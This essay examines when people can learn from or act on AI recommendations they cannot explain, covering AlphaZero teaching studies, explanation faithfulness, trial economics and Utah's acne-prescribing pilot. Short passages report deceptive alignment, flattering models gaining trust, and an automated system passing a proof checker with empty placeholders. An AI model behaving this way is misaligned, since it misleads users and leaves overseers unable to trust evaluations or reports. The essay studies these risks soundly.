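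Most of the directions it found were useless or already familiar. The team looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. To test whether each concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

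To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in the network's activity, first using AlphaZero's games and then grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They first tried a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

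| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept because it involved only four grandmasters and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. To check for a similar effect in the AI students, the team trained some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. The team did not run this comparison with the grandmasters, so the study doesn't show whether they learned the particular concepts.

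In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

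Chess players already knew about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what these puzzles had in common. People may therefore be able to learn a machine's strategy from examples before anyone can describe it.

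### Finds that people use without learning from them

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. A biologist can use the predicted shape to look for a place where a drug might attach, without knowing how the program made the prediction. Brinkmann and colleagues say that AlphaFold performs this task at a superhuman level, but that its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions as AlphaGo's did.

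Brinkmann and colleagues offer AlphaFold as an illustration and did not test what biologists have learned from it. People in the network game kept using the strategy after the machines had gone, but biologists who lost access to AlphaFold would keep only the protein shapes it had already predicted, not its ability to predict new ones. Brinkmann and colleagues add that AI systems increasingly learn from one another's outputs, so they could pass on useful strategies that people never understand.

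A mathematical proof gives people more to learn from, because they can check every step, but it may not show how anyone could have thought of it. This is partly why Impagliazzo wanted a human to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In the interview published by The Standard, he says that access to the AI model is the closest substitute for a discoverer's explanation of their thinking. With access, researchers could give the model similar problems and see what it tries, but the companies that own the models decide who gets it.

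### Do written explanations help?

Neither teaching experiment used written explanations. The players in the network game never saw one another's descriptions of their strategies, and Schut and colleagues chose to show AlphaZero's moves partly to avoid errors in generated explanations. A language model could perhaps write the explanations.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero to try to explain chess positions in words. They first trained the connection on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces would attack a given square after a series of moves. The combined model, called QUEEN, then explained the positions its best candidate moves would lead to and merged these explanations into one for the current position. Finally, they trained QUEEN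 to produce the merged explanation directly.

After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the typical grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. Bhaskar and colleagues judged QUEEN's explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, its success in tactical puzzles, and a language model's ratings of how coherent the writing was. None of these measures shows whether people play better after reading the explanations, or whether the reasons given led to the move.

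An explanation can be useful even if it isn't *faithful*, that is, even if it doesn't give the real reasons for a choice. If QUEEN writes that a move wins a rook in three turns, a player can check the sequence on a board. The claim may be correct even if Leela's network favoured the move for some other reason. But someone who wants to predict what the program will do in a different position needs the real reason.

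Training can improve a model's choices without improving its explanations. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. Its reinforcement learning included no reward for using Go terms correctly, because the developers knew of no language model that could judge this. In one example, LoGos wrote that a move neutralised an attack and built a solid base. The developers say a player would normally describe the move as cutting the opponent's stones apart and punishing an overambitious move.

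Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested a further-trained version of LoGos on *atari*, a basic term for a move that threatens to capture stones on the next turn. They made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the placement of one stone, so that the same move was atari in only one of them. The model labelled both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it called the move atari both times.

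The model's labels were still related to its preferences. In the positions where the move was not atari, it was also a bad move. When the model clearly preferred one of the two main options in these positions, it chose the bad move 91% of the time if it wrongly labelled the move atari (about 65 positions) and 50% of the time if it correctly labelled it not atari (about 22 positions). These samples are small, and the figures don't show that the label caused the preference, but they suggest that an explanation can match what a model prefers and still be wrong about the board. The test also covered only one small model, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems.

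A better test of faithfulness is to change the stated reason and see whether the choice changes. Suppose a program recommends opening the oven early because the dough is wet. If it gives the same advice for dry dough, wetness probably wasn't the deciding factor, although the program could have a separate reason in that case. Similarly, the loan test by Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality and exposed a reason that the model's written summaries had left out.

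## When should people act on a recommendation they cannot explain?

Even a faithful explanation may be too long or too technical for the person making the decision, but they may still be able to check the result. For example, someone can immediately tell whether a key turns a lock by trying it, without knowing how the lock works.

### Checking a result without knowing the reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is still sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors used both because patients who took them did better. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that doctors can judge AI by the same standard, whether or not it explains its outputs. It also cites an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation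 for at least one of their symptoms.

A plausible explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that smaller operations worked as well. A patient who asked for the reasons would have heard a convincing argument for a larger operation than necessary.

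Knowing the reason for a prediction can show where it will stop being accurate. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct for the hospital's records, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. New records from the same hospital would have confirmed the prediction. People had to ask why asthma seemed to protect patients before they could see that sending those patients home would be dangerous.

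*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* rejects the comparison with medicines because medicine requires different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. Another difference is that aspirin tablets are nearly identical, so a trial of 10,000 tablets is good evidence about the next one. An AI system may give every patient different advice. A trial then measures the quality of its advice overall, and a good record in ordinary cases is weak evidence about a very strange recommendation.

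A computer can check a mathematical proof without anyone following the argument. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, proposes that AI systems used for serious decisions should have to state their most important claims in a form that a computer can check. Claims based on false premises would still pass, as Park accepts, and checking can also require expertise. One team had an automated system translate the disproof of the unit distance conjecture into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing, and only someone who knew the mathematics would have noticed.

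### Can people check the result, and can they undo the action?

The need for understanding depends largely on how cheaply people can check a result and whether they can undo the action. These examples show the four combinations:

| | People can undo the action | People can't undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to check** | Changing the order of a delivery van's stops | Permanently deleting 10,000 files that a program lists as duplicates |
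| **Costly to check** | Starting school an hour later to improve exam results | Withdrawing life support because a program predicts that treatment will fail |

The delivery company doesn't need to know why the program sends the van past the same church twice, because it can try the new route on Monday and return to the old one on Tuesday. A computer can compare every pair of files, and it has to do so before anyone deletes them. If the files match, it hardly matters how the program found them.

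The later school day might take years to show a benefit. Schools could return to their old hours, but pupils couldn't repeat the years spent on the new ones. It would make sense to start with a few schools and look for early signs of harm, such as worse attendance.

Withdrawing life support is the hardest case because a mistake may never come to light. If doctors act on a prediction that treatment will fail, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that disputes over ending treatment often arise because families don't know the main reason for it, which makes an unexplained recommendation especially unsuitable. It also considers whether a more accurate prediction might be worth the loss of openness, but researchers can measure that accuracy only on patients whose treatment continued despite a bad forecast, and there will be fewer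 of them if doctors follow the program.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of gaining 10 units of benefit and a 40% chance of losing 30. Adopting it everywhere is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6

A government could instead try the policy on 1% of cases and extend it only if it works. If the policy is good, the government eventually gains the full 10. If it is bad, the loss is 1% of 30, or 0.3. The trial is therefore worth

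0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 5.88

The government can make this gain without ever learning why the policy works.

The calculation assumes that any harm shows early, shows at small scale and can be stopped. It also treats the delay as free and the trial's verdict as always right. Suppose instead that a trial fails to detect a bad policy with probability m, and the government then extends it. The value becomes

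0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × [0.3 × (1 − m) + 30 × m] = 5.88 − 11.88m

This stays above zero as long as m is below about 0.49, so even a trial that detects a bad policy only slightly more than half the time is worth running. A larger possible loss leaves less room for error. If the bad outcome is a loss of 3,000 instead of 30, a trial with a perfect verdict is worth −6, because the 1% of cases in the trial could alone lose 30.

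Harm doesn't always show early. Asbestos usually takes decades to make people ill, so a one-year trial would have shown that it was cheap and fireproof but missed the harm. Rare harms are also easy to miss. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in a trial with 300 patients.

Some harms appear only at full scale. A shortcut down a side street may save time for 1% of drivers but cause a traffic jam when everyone uses it. Other harms continue after the trial ends. A plant that spreads by itself won't stay in the test field, so a trial on 1% of the land may end up affecting all of it.

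A capable AI system might also behave differently during the trial than afterwards. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites research on deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its designers' aims during an evaluation but pursues other goals once in use. A trial of such a system would give false reassurance even if every measurement was accurate.

Off-policy evaluation can help researchers choose which policies to try first, but it can't replace a trial of an action that nobody has taken.

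### The cost of refusing

A government that rejects every unexplained proposal gets zero in this example, so it gives up an average gain of almost 5.9 per proposal. If doctors had followed the same rule, patients would have gone without aspirin for about 70 years. Such losses are hard to see. A hospital will investigate a death caused by a new treatment, but probably not one that an untried treatment could have prevented.

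People may also overestimate the alternative to AI advice. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* argues that India should compare AI prescribing with the care people actually get, not with an ideal consultation that may never happen. It cites a review of 66 Indian studies in which, on average, 64.4% of people had self-medicated.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI becomes more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have a duty to align their verdicts with the AI's unless something outweighs that duty. Suppose a doctor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, with the AI right on 27% and the doctor right on 7%. So when the doctor thinks the AI's advice is wrong, the advice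 will be right about four times in five.

Whether people should act on a recommendation they cannot explain depends on the AI's accuracy in similar cases. Suppose an AI is right in only 60% of unusual cases, while a doctor is still right in 70%. When the two disagree in these cases, the AI will be right 39% of the time. A doctor who knew only the AI's overall record would mistakenly defer to it.

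### The case against deference

People who rely on a system may lose the skills they need to check it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents create the same problem. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Some of the evidence about AI agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

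A popular compromise is to allow unexplained systems only when a person supervises them. The review that compares AI with lithium concludes that concerns about rights and fairness rule out unexplained systems that act alone, but not supervised ones. This works only if supervisors can still recognise a bad recommendation, and their ability to do so may decline the longer they use the system.

Deference also makes people easier to manipulate. A shopping assistant that recommends an unfamiliar brand may have found a bargain, or its owner may earn a commission. A shopper who gets no reasons and can't test the product can't tell which. The system may also gain people's trust by flattering them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering models endorsed users' behaviour more often than other people did, and users trusted those models more. If developers train a system to get its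 recommendations accepted, they may reward persuasion as well as good advice.

There is also a political objection. Suppose an AI sets every household's taxes and the economy improves. A family that owes twice as much as its neighbours will want to know why, and it can't dispute the system's good record the way it could dispute a reason. John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if its use can be justified in terms that citizens can understand. David Estlund argued that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree whenever somebody could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does.

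Rost uses these ideas to judge an imaginary superintelligent authority with limited powers, and finds serious failures on four of six tests. Better institutions might keep its powers limited and let society cope if it broke down. Rost thinks the other two failures, reasoning that citizens can't follow and a permanent imbalance of power, would require new political theory. People already obey central banks whose models few of them understand, but elected governments can monitor a central bank and take back its powers.

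Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority provides the strongest defence of deference. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people act on reasons they already have. A walker crossing a bog in fog will do better by following an experienced guide, even if she can't explain how she chooses each step. The walker lets the guide decide where he puts his feet, but he keeps his own aim of getting home. He doesn't have to understand her reasoning, as long as he can find out how often her walkers arrive safely.

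Rost points out that this defence fails if people can't judge the authority's performance for themselves, which may happen with a superintelligence. This problem will be more serious in some fields than others. Patients can count how many people recovered, however clever the doctor was, but citizens can't easily tell whether a foreign policy prevented a war. The defence also requires the authority to know what people want, since a guide who knows every safe path may still not know whether a walker would rather arrive late or get wet.

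### How people respond to advice

Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust algorithms less than they should (*algorithm aversion*) and sometimes more than they should (part of *algorithm appreciation*). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how far to trust a language model. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some models to argue for the correct answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one.

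When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell helpful models from misleading ones. A consistently helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the wrong model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. In a comparison that included feedback, participants accepted advice from language models 83% of the time and from other people 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

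People in an earlier test had got fewer than half of the questions right, so it was reasonable for participants to listen to advice at first. Experts might be harder to mislead about their own subject, but they would also find it hard to learn from mistakes that nobody showed them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64% of the time. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time.

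The study's counts also show that the physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had always adopted the model's answer, better than they did by using their own judgement. They would have scored 94% if they had always known whether to believe the model or themselves. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study of complex sepsis cases, however, always following the program would have led to the best treatment much less often than the physicians' own choices did. Neither complete deference nor case-by-case judgement is always better.

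Sources had a mixed effect on the dermatology physicians. When the model was wrong, physicians who thought none of its sources supported its answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, a source that appears to support a wrong answer could be worse than no source.

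*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changing how an AI's advice was presented had a similar effect. Participants rejected 32% of the correct advice and 44% of the incorrect advice with one version, and 23% and 35% with another. The second version led people to accept more of the advice, but didn't make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

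Feedback on results therefore seems more useful than more persuasive presentation. When results will take years to appear, people can at least record what they don't understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a test for anyone who approves an advanced AI system. Approvers would have to show that they can explain, use and challenge the case for the system's safety, predict what would follow from it and revise it when the evidence changes. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers applied the method to two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

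### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that builds trust in stages. It lets a Nolla Health app prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their faces and answer questions about their health, then the AI scores the acne and chooses a treatment. It may choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

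The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of supervision. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. HealthDay reports that this stage covers the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions directly and physicians review them every week. After that, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%.

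The company can advance only if the AI's prescriptions agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and the AI never misses a *hard stop*, a fact such as pregnancy that should make it refuse to prescribe. A severe reaction or critical failure returns every prescription to human review. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the agreement doesn't protect the company from legal liability.

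The state's rule resembles the two questions about checking and undoing. The state is less willing to test the system when a wrong answer could do more harm and when that harm would be harder to undo. Acne creams are an easy case because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and can usually reverse by stopping the cream. One patient's reaction doesn't affect anyone else's skin, so a small trial should show most of the common problems.

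A small trial can't rule out rare serious reactions. If none of the first 100 patients has one, the true rate could be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be 0.6%. The monthly sample would have a 10% chance of catching a single bad prescription and an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. Doctors' long experience with these medicines provides further reassurance that the pilot is too small to give.

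The possible benefit is easier access to treatment. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that, by the company's figures, the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and 11 counties have no dermatologist. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that an AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as a person, and doubts that it can.

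An earlier Utah pilot, which allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions, caused more conflict. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose now oversees the reviews. Patients can know who checks the AI's work and who can stop it, though they may never understand how it reads a photograph.

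The pilot tests whether an AI can safely do what physicians already do. The short list resembles a quantilizer's trusted distribution, because the AI can't recommend a treatment that doctors haven't already accepted. The agreement test is stricter, because the reviewing physicians might reject an unusual choice from the list even if the AI had discovered that it worked better for some patients. Enough of these rejections would keep the AI in the first stage. To test a surprising treatment, the state would have to compare patients' skin after treatment with that of similar patients who received the usual care.
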